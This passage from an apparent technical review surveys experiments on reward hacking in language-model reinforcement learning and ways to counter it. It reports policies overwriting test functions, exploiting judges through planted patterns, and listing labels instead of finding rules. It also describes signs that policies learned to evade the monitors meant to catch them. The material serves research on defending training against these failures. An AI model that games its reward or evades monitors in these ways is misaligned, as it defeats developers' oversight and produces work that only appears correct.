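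In their main experiment, the policy exploited a flaw in 12 runs. The first pattern it exploited had the highest exposure in all 12, but the highest false positive rate in only 6. Exposure did not predict which pattern the policy exploited later. In several runs, a pattern that the judge accepted more often eventually replaced the first one.

The policy exploited the verifier only on hard problems, which it had initially solved once or twice in eight attempts. On these, a trick that the verifier accepts is often the only rollout in its group of eight to pass, which gives it an advantage of 2.65. When six of the eight pass, each passing rollout gets an advantage of only 0.58. A verifier can therefore seem safe on easy problems and fail when the developer moves to harder ones.

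A judge's overall accuracy was a misleading guide to whether the policy would exploit it. Fine-tuning a judge with 93.3% accuracy produced one with 97.9% accuracy. On hard problems, the policy exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs but the original in only one, because the fine-tuned judge accepted the meaningless patterns more often.

However, Lyu and colleagues had to plant these patterns in the policy. Only 19 of 174,760 responses from the original model contained any of them, and without planting, the policy did not exploit any flaws within 300 steps. Their experiment therefore tests real flaws at artificial frequencies. Planting may be unnecessary with longer training. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, a policy exploited a judge with a trick that no one had planted.

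Ordinary training data can also trigger cheating. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models arithmetic puzzles in which they could either find a solution or rewrite the test. They first fine-tuned the models on about 15,600 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini, selected because they passed the test, but 1.2% of these had passed by cheating. Two models that had not cheated before this fine-tuning came to cheat in 80% to 90% of attempts during reinforcement learning. Llama-3.1-8B hardly cheated, so exposure to cheating was not enough on its own to cause it.

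The toy experiments therefore identify the right variables, but their round numbers do not transfer to real training, where a judge may accept a trick only some of the time and a policy may produce it too rarely for training to reinforce it. Most of the evidence also comes from Qwen models. In Gupta and Joshi's survey, 44 of the 46 studies that trained a policy used one.

A dangerous flaw can be too rare to notice in an average false positive rate, even when the developer measures that rate on the policy's own responses. In the main experiment of Lyu and colleagues, the lowest exposure that led to exploitation was 1.92 rewarded responses per step, or 0.75% of all responses. Finding such a flaw requires counting each suspicious pattern separately, and Lyu and colleagues sampled 4,000 responses from each starting policy to do so.

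## Experiments with dropping or down-weighting suspect samples

Corrections based on known error rates treat every accepted response alike. Other methods, which don't need error rates, look for signs that a particular reward is wrong, such as a high loss, an unusual gradient or disagreement among judges, and then drop the sample, reduce its weight or replace its reward.

### Small loss as a sign of a correct label

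Co-teaching and MentorNet, both supervised methods, treat a small loss as a sign of a correct label. This depends on a fixed dataset whose examples do not come from the network being trained. In RLVR, the policy generates its own examples and gives high probability to the mistakes it makes often, so those mistakes can look like correctly labeled samples.

*Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* tested small-loss selection on Qwen3-4B-Base, using 800 math problems, half with wrong labels. Active wrong labels were answers the model had just generated, and inactive ones were strings it was unlikely to produce. The table gives average percent accuracy on six math benchmarks.

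| Training | Active wrong labels | Inactive wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.8 | 24.8 |
| Plain GRPO | 35.5 | 36.1 |
| Random selection of samples | 34.8 | 38.0 |
| Small-loss selection | 18.1 | 36.6 |

With active labels, small-loss selection left the model worse than it was before training. Random selection did nearly as well as plain GRPO, so the smaller number of samples did not cause the decline.

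The study attributes the drop to groups in which every rollout gets the same reward, which have the smallest losses and give the policy no learning signal. This cannot fully explain the result. Inactive labels produce the most groups of this type, since no rollout matches the label, yet small-loss selection did no harm there. A lack of signal would also leave the model near its starting score, but it ended 7 points lower. The filter probably kept wrong labels that matched the model's usual mistakes.

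The same rule works against rare correct answers to hard problems. In the earlier example of a prompt that the policy solves 2% of the time, only 14% of accepted rollouts were correct, so a filter that removes isolated successes would remove about six wrong rewards for every right one. Isolated successes look the same if the verifier accepts only 0.1% of wrong responses, but then 94% of accepted rollouts are correct, and almost everything the filter removes is good data.

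### Predicting the reward from similar cases

Chen, Zhu and Perrault (2025), in *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards*, developed an earlier remedy for agents that receive random reward errors of unknown size. They divide the range of rewards into $n$ intervals of width $\ell$ and train a second network, the reward critic, to predict which interval the observed reward will fall in, given the agent's situation and action. The agent then trains on

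$$\hat r = \tilde r + \ell\,(\hat y - \tilde y)$$

where $\tilde r$ is the observed reward, $\tilde y$ is the number of its interval, and $\hat y$ is the interval that the critic considers most likely. If similar actions nearly always earn about 9 and one earns 2, the critic moves the 2 back to about 9.

This works if errors depend only on the true reward and the true reward is the one observed most often. For a verifier with rewards of 0 and 1, the second condition requires both error rates to be below 50%, which is stricter than a positive $J$. A verifier that accepts 40% of correct responses and 10% of wrong ones has $J = 0.3$, so a policy could still learn from its uncorrected rewards. But the verifier rejects most responses of both kinds, so a well-trained critic would predict 0 for everything, leaving no signal to learn from.

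Rare successes are a problem here too. With an ordinary classification loss, the critic tends to place unfamiliar cases in the most common interval, which lowers the high rewards that an improving agent reaches for the first time. Chen and colleagues therefore multiply each example's loss by $1 + |\hat y - \tilde y|/(n-1)$, which doubles the weight when the predicted and observed intervals are as far apart as possible. They also train several critics with different numbers of intervals and use their losses to infer the right number.

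The framework had the best return, or came within 5% of it, in 44 of 48 settings, compared with 11 for the best competing method. The experiments used conventional reinforcement learning tasks with random errors, not language models. If a verifier always accepted a certain keyword, the critic would learn to predict acceptance.

### Dropping groups with identical rewards

DAPO, the variant of GRPO that Egashira and colleagues used, drops groups in which all rollouts have the same reward and samples new prompts to fill the batch. It drops these groups because they provide no learning signal, on the assumption that identical rewards mean the prompt is currently too easy or too hard.

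Both false positives and false negatives from the verifier violate that assumption. If a checker accepts 10% of wrong responses at random, 57% of groups with eight wrong rollouts contain at least one accepted response, and the filter keeps those groups as informative. False negatives make the filter discard informative groups. When the policy solves a hard prompt one time in eight, 66% of groups contain a correct rollout, but if the checker rejects half of the correct responses, the filter keeps only 40% of groups.

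Plain GRPO would also learn nothing from the dropped groups, so the filter does not cause this loss. It saves computation but does not correct the errors. Permanently removing such prompts loses more training signal, because they remain unavailable even if the verifier or the policy later improves.

DAPO and other variants did no better than plain GRPO when Zhu and Kang trained with half the labels wrong. On problems from AIME, a math competition, GRPO and DAPO both showed signs of collapse after 400 steps, while a model trained on clean labels kept improving. DAPO keeps groups in which some rollouts are marked correct and others incorrect, and a wrong label that matches some of the rollouts produces such a group.

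### Regularization

Regularization restricts how the policy learns from all samples, without marking any as suspect or discarding them. The hope is that wrong rewards will lose more influence than right ones.

*From Exploration to Exploitation* (2025) controls entropy, a measure of how evenly the policy spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. Early in training, the method raises entropy so that the policy keeps trying alternatives instead of fitting wrong labels. Later it lowers entropy to make the policy more decisive. The main test used Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a model that reads images and text, on ScreenSpot, a benchmark for locating items in screenshots:

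| Share of noisy labels | Accuracy without the method | Accuracy with the method |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 82.2% | 83.6% |
| 50% | 76.2% | 80.2% |
| 100% | 71.0% | 75.8% |

The gain was largest when every label was noisy, so the method cannot work by separating good labels from bad ones. Gupta and Joshi note that researchers have tested it only on random label corruption and that the benefit depends on the underlying model.

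Simpler regularizers had small effects in the math experiment above. A confidence penalty, which discourages very certain predictions, added 1.1 points to plain GRPO with active labels and 2.0 with inactive ones. Label smoothing, which trains the model toward less certain targets, subtracted 0.4 points with active labels and added 1.8 with inactive ones. Training only to make the model more certain of each token, without labels, lowered accuracy from 24.8% to 17.3%.

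In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) penalize large gradients. This steers training toward flat regions, where small changes to the weights barely change the reward. They derive a link between how flat a solution is and how accurate a reward model is there, and find that gradient size and reward accuracy are correlated in training from human feedback. Periodically resetting the reference model in the KL penalty also led to flatter regions with more accurate rewards.

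Their method kept the policy from focusing on format in math training with rule-based rewards, and from exploiting a model judge on math problems. Both are systematic errors, so the evidence covers more than random noise. The assumption could still fail, since a trick that works on every prompt may be just as flat as a sound method. The limit that Moya and colleagues proved for any method that uses only the verifier's record also applies to regularization.

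A related method restricts the direction of updates. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* reports that the main directions of weight change shift much more in runs with reward hacking than in clean runs. The method keeps each gradient within a set of directions taken from a clean reference, which delayed the use of shortcuts in math training. It needs a trustworthy reference and would also block useful learning outside those directions.

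### Replacing labels with the majority answer

The best result in the 800-problem experiment came from online label refinement, which changes suspect labels instead of dropping them. Early in training, accuracy rose at a similar pace on problems with right and wrong labels. The study attributes this to shared weights, because learning to solve correctly labeled problems also helps with the others. The policy's most common answer to a mislabeled problem can therefore become correct.

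The method trains on the given labels for the first few epochs. For each problem, it records the majority answer among eight rollouts and the share of rollouts that give it. It then fits a line to that share over time. If the slope exceeds a threshold and the current majority answer has been the most frequent majority so far, that answer replaces the label.

The method raised average accuracy from 35.5% to 41.9% with active wrong labels and from 36.1% to 44.9% with inactive ones. The majority answer was correct on more than 90% of the problems the method selected. Using the majority answer as the label on every problem, without the method's two tests, reached 36.9%.

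The size of the gain is doubtful, however. The gain appeared with active labels at a slope threshold of 0.05, but thresholds of 0.025 and 0.075 gave 35.4% and 36.8%, close to plain GRPO, so it may be partly luck. With 4,000 problems, the method added 3.6 and 5.6 points, but on a model with 8 billion parameters it added only 1.2 and 0.3.

Hard problems are again the main weakness. The supporting theorem assumes that the policy is already more likely to produce the correct answer than the wrong label. If the label is right but the policy reaches it only once in eight attempts, a common wrong answer whose share is growing can replace the label.

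### Gradient fingerprints

A response can also be suspect because of how it reaches a correct answer. Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, study math and coding prompts that leak the solution, for example disguised as a problem ID, and multiple-choice logic questions that a model can guess. The model may use the shortcut and still write plausible reasoning. Their method assumes that sound and shortcut responses produce different gradients:

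1. Choose the five layers where the model's internal representation changes most from the layer before.
2. Attach small sets of extra weights to these layers and compute the gradient that would make the response more likely.
3. Compress this gradient with a fixed random projection and scale it to length one. The result is the fingerprint.
4. Sort the fingerprints into two clusters, and have an expert inspect the 16 responses nearest the center of each to decide which cluster contains shortcuts.
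5. Score each response by how close it is to the shortcut cluster compared with the other one.

Step 4 is a small audit. Clustering can separate two ways of answering but cannot establish which is sound, so the 32 inspections add information missing from the verifier's record. In the experiments, a strong language model served as the expert.

On logic and coding, the method's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was around 80%. TRACE, which measures how early the reasoning can be cut off and still yield the answer, scored about 60%. A language model that read the reasoning scored about 40% on logic and 10% on coding.

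Wang and colleagues applied the filter outside reinforcement learning. They stopped training before shortcuts became dominant, sampled new responses, kept those with correct answers, and fine-tuned the model on the ones that passed the filter. The table gives accuracy in percent, which for math and code counts only answers that stay correct when the leaked solution is wrong.

| Training of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct or similar | Math | Code | Logic |
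|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning without leaks | 48.4 | 36.5 | – |
| Reinforcement learning with the loophole | 5.7 | 16.2 | 44.3 |
| Checkpoint before fine-tuning | 30.5 | 19.6 | 45.6 |
| Fine-tuning on a random subset | 32.0 | 15.9 | 48.3 |
| Fine-tuning on a subset chosen by TRACE | 35.0 | 15.4 | 50.4 |
| Fine-tuning on a subset chosen by fingerprints | 37.1 | 23.3 | 53.5 |

Filtering by fingerprint outperformed the alternatives on all three tasks, but on math it closed only about a third of the gap to clean training. About 12% of the math responses it kept still depended on the leak. Detection also worsened once more than 90% of responses used the shortcut, because the clustering tends to produce groups of similar size. For the same reason, the filter could discard many sound responses when shortcuts are rare.

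### Discounting rollouts that resemble a shortcut

Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, apply a filter during training. Their models solved LeetCode programming problems but could also overwrite the function that ran the tests. Phi-4-mini, a 4-billion-parameter model, ended up exploiting this in 99.9% of responses.

To recognize the exploit, they wrote 80 pairs of sentences about everyday work, one taking an illegitimate shortcut and the other doing the job properly. The average difference between the model's internal activations on 60 of these pairs gives a shortcut direction $d$. Each rollout's score is the projection of its activations onto $d$, which they standardize within the group to get $z$. When $z$ is positive, the reward $r$ becomes

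$$r' = r\,\bigl(1 - \alpha\,\sigma(z)\bigr), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

and other rewards stay the same. (The paper describes taking the activations from the prompt's last token, but that would give every rollout in a group the same score.) GRPO computes the advantages afterwards, so standardization does not cancel the change.

"Discount" understates what this does at the main setting, $\alpha = 2$. Since $\sigma(z)$ is above 0.5 for any positive $z$, every rollout with an above-average shortcut score receives a negative reward if the verifier accepts it. At $\alpha = 1$, where the formula is a true discount, Phi-4-mini still exploited the tests 84.0% of the time. The large improvement came only with $\alpha = 2$:

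| Model | Exploit rate without filter | Exploit rate with filter | Problems solved without filter | Problems solved with filter | Solved after training without the loophole |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 99.9% | 24.9% | 1.2% | 12.0% | 15.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 78.9% | 15.1% | 1.9% | 5.1% | 6.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 79.0% | 18.1% | 11.5% | 20.1% | – |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.2% | 16.0% | 14.0% | 24.5% | – |

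Even without the loophole, training a small model on these medium and hard problems reached only 15.2%. At 12.0%, the filter therefore recovered about three quarters of the lost ability. With a penalty based on Claude 4.5 Haiku's verdicts, Phi-4-mini had an exploit rate of 31.6% and solved 8.1% of problems.

The filter also inevitably penalizes some honest rollouts, because some rollouts in any group whose scores vary will score above average, even if none of them cheats. In training without the loophole, this did surprisingly little harm. Phi-4-mini solved 15.0% of problems with the filter and 15.2% without it. If the scores are unrelated to correctness in honest groups, the filter acts like random false negatives, which slow learning but don't reverse it.

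All this evidence concerns one obvious exploit, which still appeared in a quarter of Phi-4-mini's responses. Wu and Tang acknowledge that restricting access to the tests is generally simpler.

### Dropping or penalizing flagged rollouts

Once a monitor has flagged a rollout, the developer can drop it or lower its reward. *Steering RL Training*, a December 2025 LessWrong post, compared these options on Qwen3-4B with nearly the same loophole. The penalty equaled the reward for a correct solution, so a flagged exploit earned no more than an ordinary failure.

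Suppose the monitor flags the one accepted wrong rollout in the earlier group of eight. With the penalty, that rollout has an advantage of −0.58 and the two correct ones have 1.73. If the developer drops the flagged rollout instead, the correct ones have 1.58 and the dropped one has 0, so training neither promotes nor discourages the exploit.

With a perfect monitor, penalizing exploits and dropping them both worked. The penalty kept the exploit rate near 0%, while dropping left it at 0.9% and slowly rising. Responses that solved the problem but also overwrote the tests still earned full reward, which reinforced the overwriting. Both methods produced models that solved more problems than one trained without the loophole, but the post does not explain why.

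With imperfect monitors, exploits exceeded 20% in four runs that dropped flagged rollouts but in only one that penalized them. At equal monitor accuracy, however, dropping left the model about 2 points better at coding, since penalizing a wrongly flagged solution teaches the policy to avoid good code. Dropping was also counterproductive in one run where the filter removed more than half of the rollouts, because the exploits it missed then made up a larger part of each update.

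A monitor's average accuracy did not predict whether it would prevent exploitation. A probe, a simple classifier applied to the model's activations, was right only 80% of the time during training, but no run with the penalty learned the exploit. With a perfect monitor that had 10% of its verdicts flipped at random, one run in three learned it. A judge based on Claude Haiku 4.5 was right about half the time but caught roughly 85% to 95% of exploits. Using this judge as a penalty still gave protection but greatly reduced coding ability. When it was used to drop rollouts instead, two of the three runs learned to cheat.

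In runs where the policy learned the exploit, the monitors' accuracy fell by about 16 points over training. *Steering RL Training* describes signs that the policy had learned to evade the monitors, though there were too few runs to be sure.

### Combining several judges

Statistical aggregation treats disagreement among judges as a sign that a verdict is doubtful. A majority vote works well if judges err independently. More elaborate methods estimate the errors that judges share, such as those caused by favoring a certain style, and try to remove their influence.

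Gupta and Joshi cite two studies with different results. CARE, a method of the second type, beat majority voting on most benchmarks and neutralized two "master keys", short meaningless texts that make judges accept a response. In Kohli's study of nine correlated judges, aggregation closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting. Neither study tested aggregation as a reward in reinforcement learning, so its effect on a policy that can search for weaknesses the judges share is unknown.

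Aggregation can also reject an unusual but correct solution that only one judge accepts, and a panel of nine judges needs nine model calls per rollout.

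## Experiments with gated rewards and second checks

In most experiments with gates, the trusted check is the ordinary answer checker, and the gate limits the effect of a more detailed but noisier score. Other experiments add a second check because the answer checker makes mistakes.

### Quality scores that count only after a correct answer

In StructReward, Li and colleagues reward matching steps only if the final answer is right. Consider two rollouts with five steps each, both in a valid format. The first follows the reference for four steps and then makes an error that leads to a wrong answer. The second reaches the right answer by an unusual route, so only its last step matches. Their rewards are:

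| | Wrong answer, four of five steps match | Right answer, one of five steps matches |
|---|---|---|
| With the veto | 0.10 | 0.52 |
| Without the veto | 0.79 | 0.52 |

Under the veto, a wrong answer receives at most 0.10 and a right answer at least 0.25, so no set of step scores can rank a wrong answer above a right one.

Zheng and colleagues prove a similar guarantee for their gradient bonus. Leaving out a small format penalty, their reward is

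$$r = \begin{cases} 1 + \beta\,\max(0,\; b - \bar b) & \text{if the answer checker accepts} \\ 0 & \text{if it rejects} \end{cases}$$

Here $b$ measures how closely the rollout's gradient resembles that of an expert's solution, $\bar b$ is the average of $b$ over the accepted rollouts in the group, and $\beta = 0.5$. For EnGRICH, Li and colleagues use a judge that picks the better of two responses. They give it a reward of $1 + \lambda q$ for a right pick and 0 for a wrong one, where $\lambda$ is a positive weight and $q$ is the quality of the judge's critique. They define $q = 2m/(2m+u+2e)$, where $m$ is the number of key points the critique covers correctly, $u$ the number it misses and $e$ the number it misstates.

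These guarantees concern the order of the rewards, but GRPO trains on advantages. Suppose the checker accepts all eight rollouts in a group, and Zheng and colleagues' bonus gives four of them a reward of 1.05 and the others 1. Without the bonus, every advantage would be zero. With it, the mean is 1.025 and the standard deviation 0.025, so the advantages are +1 and −1, and training discourages four correct answers. When every rollout is right, a quality score determines the advantages, however small its weight in the reward.

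A quality score can favor one valid method over another. On six training problems, Zheng and colleagues found that correct rollouts had an average similarity of 0.45 when they used the expert's method and 0.13 when they used a different one.

The guarantees also assume that the answer checker is right, and a veto can make its false positives worse. If the checker mistakenly accepts the first rollout in the StructReward example, that rollout's reward rises from 0.10 to 1.04, twice that of the unusual but correct solution. The step score then favors the false positive more than a plain reward of 0 or 1 would.

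Giving the veto to the noisier check creates a different problem, because its false alarms can take credit away from correct responses. *V-Rubrics* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains models to answer questions about images using criteria that include "pitfalls", such as a common hallucination. If a model judge flags a pitfall in a response, the response loses credit for both its answer and the other criteria. The judge receives the response but not the image. If the judge had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm on each pitfall, about 14% of faultless responses to a prompt with three pitfalls would lose their credit, even when an exact check had confirmed the answer.

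### What the veto experiments isolate

Zheng and colleagues have the best-replicated results for a veto. They trained two Qwen3 base models for 400 steps on about 10,000 math problems, with 16 rollouts per prompt. The table shows the percentage of competition problems solved on the first attempt, averaged over ten training runs.

| Benchmark | 4B, plain GRPO | 4B, gated bonus | 8B, plain GRPO | 8B, gated bonus |
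|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMO-AnswerBench | 7.96 | 8.76 | 6.99 | 8.14 |
| HMMT 2025 | 3.83 | 5.00 | 4.50 | 6.00 |
| HMMT 2026 | 2.42 | 3.18 | 4.24 | 5.15 |
| AIME 2026 | 6.83 | 8.50 | 8.00 | 9.17 |

The gains are small in points but consistent. The bonus added only 8.3% to the time per training step, partly because the method computes gradients only for accepted rollouts. But the bonus draws on expert solutions that plain GRPO ignores, so we can't tell from the gains how much the gate itself contributes.

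An ablation comes closer to testing the veto. Training on gradient similarity alone, without the outcome reward, did much worse than plain GRPO on AIME 2026. But the ablation removes the reward for a correct answer as well as the veto. A cleaner test would keep that reward and give the similarity bonus to both right and wrong answers.

Models of 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters trained with StructReward scored 3.6 to 4.4 points higher on average across four image-reasoning benchmarks than the original instruction-tuned models, which had no additional training. StructReward also included fine-tuning on 5,000 worked solutions and exercises in finding errors. In the 4-billion-parameter model, removing one kind of exercise reduced the 4.1-point gain by 0.9 points, and removing another reduced it by 1.4. Li and colleagues did not train a version without the veto or one rewarded for the answer alone.

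EnGRICH has a better baseline, GRPO rewarded only for the right pick. On seven tests of judging ability, EnGRICH averaged 69.2% with Qwen3-4B, and the baseline averaged 65.9%. With Gemma3-12B, the averages were 70.3% and 67.4%. Removing the critique score from the Gemma version raised the share of right picks with unreliable critiques from 17% to 26%, so the critique score improved the critiques themselves. Again, no version rewarded good critiques that came with wrong picks.

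### A fallback when every rollout fails

Agrawal and colleagues tested a gate directly with VeriGate, which uses a process reward model only when all eight rollouts for a prompt fail. This happens often. Before training, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model failed all its attempts on 46% of prompts in MATH and 83% in the harder DAPO-MATH. One pass of ordinary GRPO lowered these figures only to 40% and 78%.

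Suppose a group had just two rollouts, both with wrong final answers. The fallback adds the scores of later steps to each step's own score:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout A, step scores | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Rollout A, summed scores | 1.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Rollout A, advantages | +1.97 | +0.45 | −0.90 |
| Rollout B, step scores | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Rollout B, summed scores | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
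| Rollout B, advantages | −0.06 | −0.56 | −0.90 |

The fallback promotes the sound opening of A and discourages the step where it went wrong.

To test the gate, Agrawal and colleagues removed it from VeriGate. They also tried a simpler reward, the product of a rollout's step scores, with and without the same gate. These are the percentages of problems solved after training the 1.5-billion-parameter model on MATH, with the average taken over six benchmarks:

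| Reward | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AMC | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer checker only | 71.1 | 39.8 | 15.1 | 24.8 |
| Product of step scores | 31.2 | 14.2 | 3.6 | 10.0 |
| Product of step scores, with the gate | 71.0 | 39.6 | 25.3 | 26.7 |
| VeriGate without the gate | 67.7 | 34.0 | 7.2 | 21.7 |
| VeriGate without summing later scores | 70.9 | 38.4 | 21.7 | 25.3 |
| VeriGate | 72.1 | 41.6 | 27.7 | 27.8 |

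Using the process reward model as the whole reward cut accuracy on GSM8K from 71.1% to 31.2%, and the gate prevented this collapse. The gate raised accuracy by an average of 16.7 points with the product of step scores and 6.1 points with VeriGate's own formula. Adding the checker's verdict to every step score without a gate did not consistently improve accuracy.

The advantage over ordinary training is less certain. The headline gain of about 20% is an average of relative gains and comes mostly from AMC, a math competition. In absolute terms, VeriGate gained 3.0 points over GRPO and 1.2 over Dr. GRPO. Agrawal and colleagues don't report how much results vary between runs.

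The collapse did not appear in the 7-billion-parameter model, which scored 92.0% on GSM8K with the product of step scores and 92.3% with the answer checker. A larger model may be less susceptible to misleading rewards, but the training method also differed. Agrawal and colleagues trained only a small set of added weights for this model, at the same low learning rate, so the policy may not have changed much under any reward. The result also depended on the process reward model. With the weaker Math-Shepherd, the smaller policy scored 36.2% on MATH-500 under the ungated product, compared with 14.2% in the table.

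Even on hard prompts, a policy can exploit a process reward model. In one comparison, where fewer than 2% of responses were correct, Agrawal and colleagues scored the policies' outputs with both process reward models:

| Training reward | Score from the model used in training | Score from Math-Shepherd | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of step scores | 0.51 | 0.03 | 1.7% |
| VeriGate | 0.20 | 0.14 | 1.6% |

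The policy trained on the product had learned to produce outputs that one scorer rated highly. VeriGate's policy got higher scores from the independent scorer, but it solved no more problems.

Imperfect step scores can still be better than none. Agrawal and colleagues trained a policy only on 2,969 MATH prompts that it had always failed, so the answer checker rarely gave any reward. Training with the checker alone led to 49.4% on GSM8K, compared with 64.5% for the ungated product and 68.0% for VeriGate.

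VeriGate's formula may also reward a policy for writing more steps, because it sums step scores. Agrawal and colleagues prove that shifting or rescaling every summed score in a group equally doesn't change the advantages, but extra steps can raise the sum for a single rollout. If step scores lie between 0 and 1, ten mediocre steps at 0.5 give the first step a value of 5, while four good ones at 0.9 give it 3.6. The gate limits the problem to groups where every rollout fails, so the risk grows as prompts get harder. On DAPO-MATH, where the process reward model's scores matched correctness least well, VeriGate would fall back on them for about four prompts in five.

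False negatives have a milder effect. If the answer checker wrongly rejects a group of eight correct rollouts, the fallback compares the correct solutions with one another, and the policy learns something from a group that would teach it nothing under GRPO.

When every rollout picks the wrong response, EnGRICH takes another approach. It shows the policy which key points one of its critiques missed and has it try again. The new attempt counts only if it picks the right response. The policy isn't shown the right answer, but when there are only two options, switching to the other one is enough to pass. Removing this step lowered the RewardBench 2 score from 59.9% to 55.7% and made little difference on most other benchmarks.

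### Appeals against false negatives

Appeals target false negatives, which Xu and colleagues found persisted during training. On average, about 20% of rollouts were false negatives, and after 12 passes through 5,000 difficult problems, about half of the prompts had produced at least one false negative.

Gupta and Joshi report that adding the 1.5-billion-parameter model TinyV as an appeal raised average accuracy by 2.6 to 2.8 points and the time per training step by 6%. The benefit was larger, up to 10%, on a benchmark that Xu and colleagues built from problems whose answers are hard to check by rule. Xu and colleagues also found that training only on problems with easily checked answers led to poor results on the hard-to-check ones. An appeal can therefore widen the range of usable training data as well as correct individual rewards.

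A more accurate checker sometimes improves the policy only slightly. Gupta and Joshi cite xVerify, a trained verifier that was far more accurate than a rule-based checker on fixed responses but added only 0.8 points when it supplied the reward. One likely reason is that false negatives mostly delay learning, and the policy can learn to write answers in a form the rules accept. But an inaccurate judge can still harm the policy. In another study they cite, judges that were right 81% of the time or less left the policy worse than before training, while those above 92% improved it.

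Gupta and Joshi note that TinyV's false positive rate is unreported, although it matters a lot on hard prompts. Suppose a strict checker accepts 60% of correct answers and no wrong ones, and an appeal judge then accepts 90% of the correct answers that the checker rejected and 5% of the wrong ones. On a prompt that the policy solves 5% of the time, adding the judge raises the share of correct answers rewarded from 60% to 96%, but about half of all rewards then go to wrong answers.

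*From Accuracy to Robustness* tested the same kind of hybrid. According to Gupta and Joshi, the hybrid gained 2.3 points but took 25.7% more training time. When the second check was the fine-tuned judge discussed earlier, the policy learned to exploit it. A judge that gave a verdict without written reasoning did not fail this way. The strict first check offers little protection against this exploitation, because it sends nearly every wrong answer on to the judge.

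### Checks that close a known loophole

Some second checks test for a property that exploiting answers lack. In a 2026 study that Gupta and Joshi summarize, Helff and colleagues trained models to infer a logical rule from labeled examples. The verifier tested only whether the answer gave each example the right label. Policies learned to list the labels instead of finding the rule, and one model did so on up to 74% of hard tasks. The training reward diverged from the true reward from about step 250, and by step 500 they differed by 3.5 points on a 10-point scale.

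The remedy was an isomorphic check, which tests the same answer on a copy of the problem with the objects renamed. A real rule still works on the copy, but a list of the original objects fails because the names no longer match. With this check as the reward, the gap stayed near zero. The check works only for tasks where the designer can change a problem's surface details without changing its solution.

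Another approach is to have ordinary programs do as much of the judging as possible. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) splits the grading of image questions into separate criteria. For criteria such as a number, a time or the position of an object, a language model extracts the value from the response and a program compares it with the target. The extractor can't see the target, so it can't copy the right value into its output. A model judge handles the remaining criteria. Neither model sees the image, because a judge that can work out the answer might give credit for something the response never stated.

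They tested these precautions on 1,000 ordinary responses and 1,000 constructed bad ones:

| Setting | Accuracy on ordinary responses | False positives, no final answer | False positives, plausible but wrong | False positives, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All precautions | 95.0% | 11.5% | 5.6% | 18.0% |
| No comparison by program | 95.3% | 15.1% | 7.1% | 21.2% |
| Target visible | 94.6% | 15.7% | 7.5% | 22.4% |
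| Image visible | 94.9% | 14.1% | 6.6% | 18.7% |

Accuracy on ordinary responses hardly changed, and it was highest when no program did the comparison, so a developer who looked only at that accuracy would have removed a useful safeguard. Adversarial responses still earned undeserved credit 18% of the time. The rate was 21.4% for criteria that a program checked, presumably because a language model still extracted the value and could be fooled.

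Yu and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B on three datasets, both with their method and with a reward for the final answer alone. Average scores over 15 benchmarks were 77.7%, 78.1% and 78.2% with their method, compared with 76.4%, 76.4% and 77.4% with the final-answer reward. They chose the best checkpoint of each run by its score on these same benchmarks, so all the figures are somewhat optimistic. The method also added finer criteria, a gate and a different way of combining scores, so the gain cannot be attributed to the program checks alone.

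A developer can also retrain a judge on inputs known to fool it. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which five of ten training runs on math problems collapsed because the policy found such inputs. Retraining the judge lowered the average number of false positives per run from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight collapses that had occurred across two datasets. But a new search found inputs that the retrained judges accepted 9% to 31% of the time. The study tested only one pairing of policy and judge, and a policy that trains for longer might find the remaining weaknesses on its own.

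When a test suite is faulty, repairing the tests may be simpler than adding another check. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* estimated that fixing the 18 worst of its 250 suites would remove about half of the false positives. In an audit of software agents cited by Gupta and Joshi, stronger graders cut successful exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% without lowering the agents' task completion rate.

### The cost of a gate in samples

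A strict gate makes rewards rarer, which is costly when they are already scarce. If the policy solves a prompt 10% of the time, the chance that a group of eight rollouts contains no success is

$$(1-0.10)^8 = 0.43$$

If the gate also rejects half of the correct answers, the success rate that training sees is 5%, and the figure becomes

$$(1-0.05)^8 = 0.66$$

The share of groups with a signal falls from 57% to 34%. To get the same number of groups with a signal, a developer would need about 1.7 times as many prompts, or about 16 rollouts per prompt instead of 8.

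Whether this is worthwhile depends on what the gate removes. Suppose that the first verifier accepts every correct answer and 10% of wrong ones, and that a veto removes 90% of these false positives but also half of the correct answers. The groups then divide as follows:

| | No rollout rewarded | At least one correct rollout rewarded | Only wrong rollouts rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| First verifier alone | 18.5% | 57.0% | 24.5% |
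| With the veto | 61.5% | 33.7% | 4.9% |
| Perfect verifier | 43.0% | 57.0% | 0% |

Without the veto, nearly a quarter of all groups reinforce only mistakes. If those mistakes are random, they largely cancel out over many groups, and the veto wastes samples. By the earlier measure, the veto even lowers $J$, from 0.90 to 0.49. If the mistakes instead share a trick that the policy can learn, having less but cleaner data is safer.

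The number of extra checks also depends on the type of gate. In this example, the first verifier accepts 19% of rollouts, so a veto examines about 1.5 of every eight rollouts and an appeal examines about 6.5. As the policy improves, the verifier accepts more rollouts, so vetoes need more checks and appeals need fewer.

### Requiring every criterion to pass

Some tasks have several requirements, and the strictest gate demands all of them. Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Ignorance or Incompetence?*, define such a reward for professional tasks as

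$$R = \prod_{k=1}^{K} v_k$$

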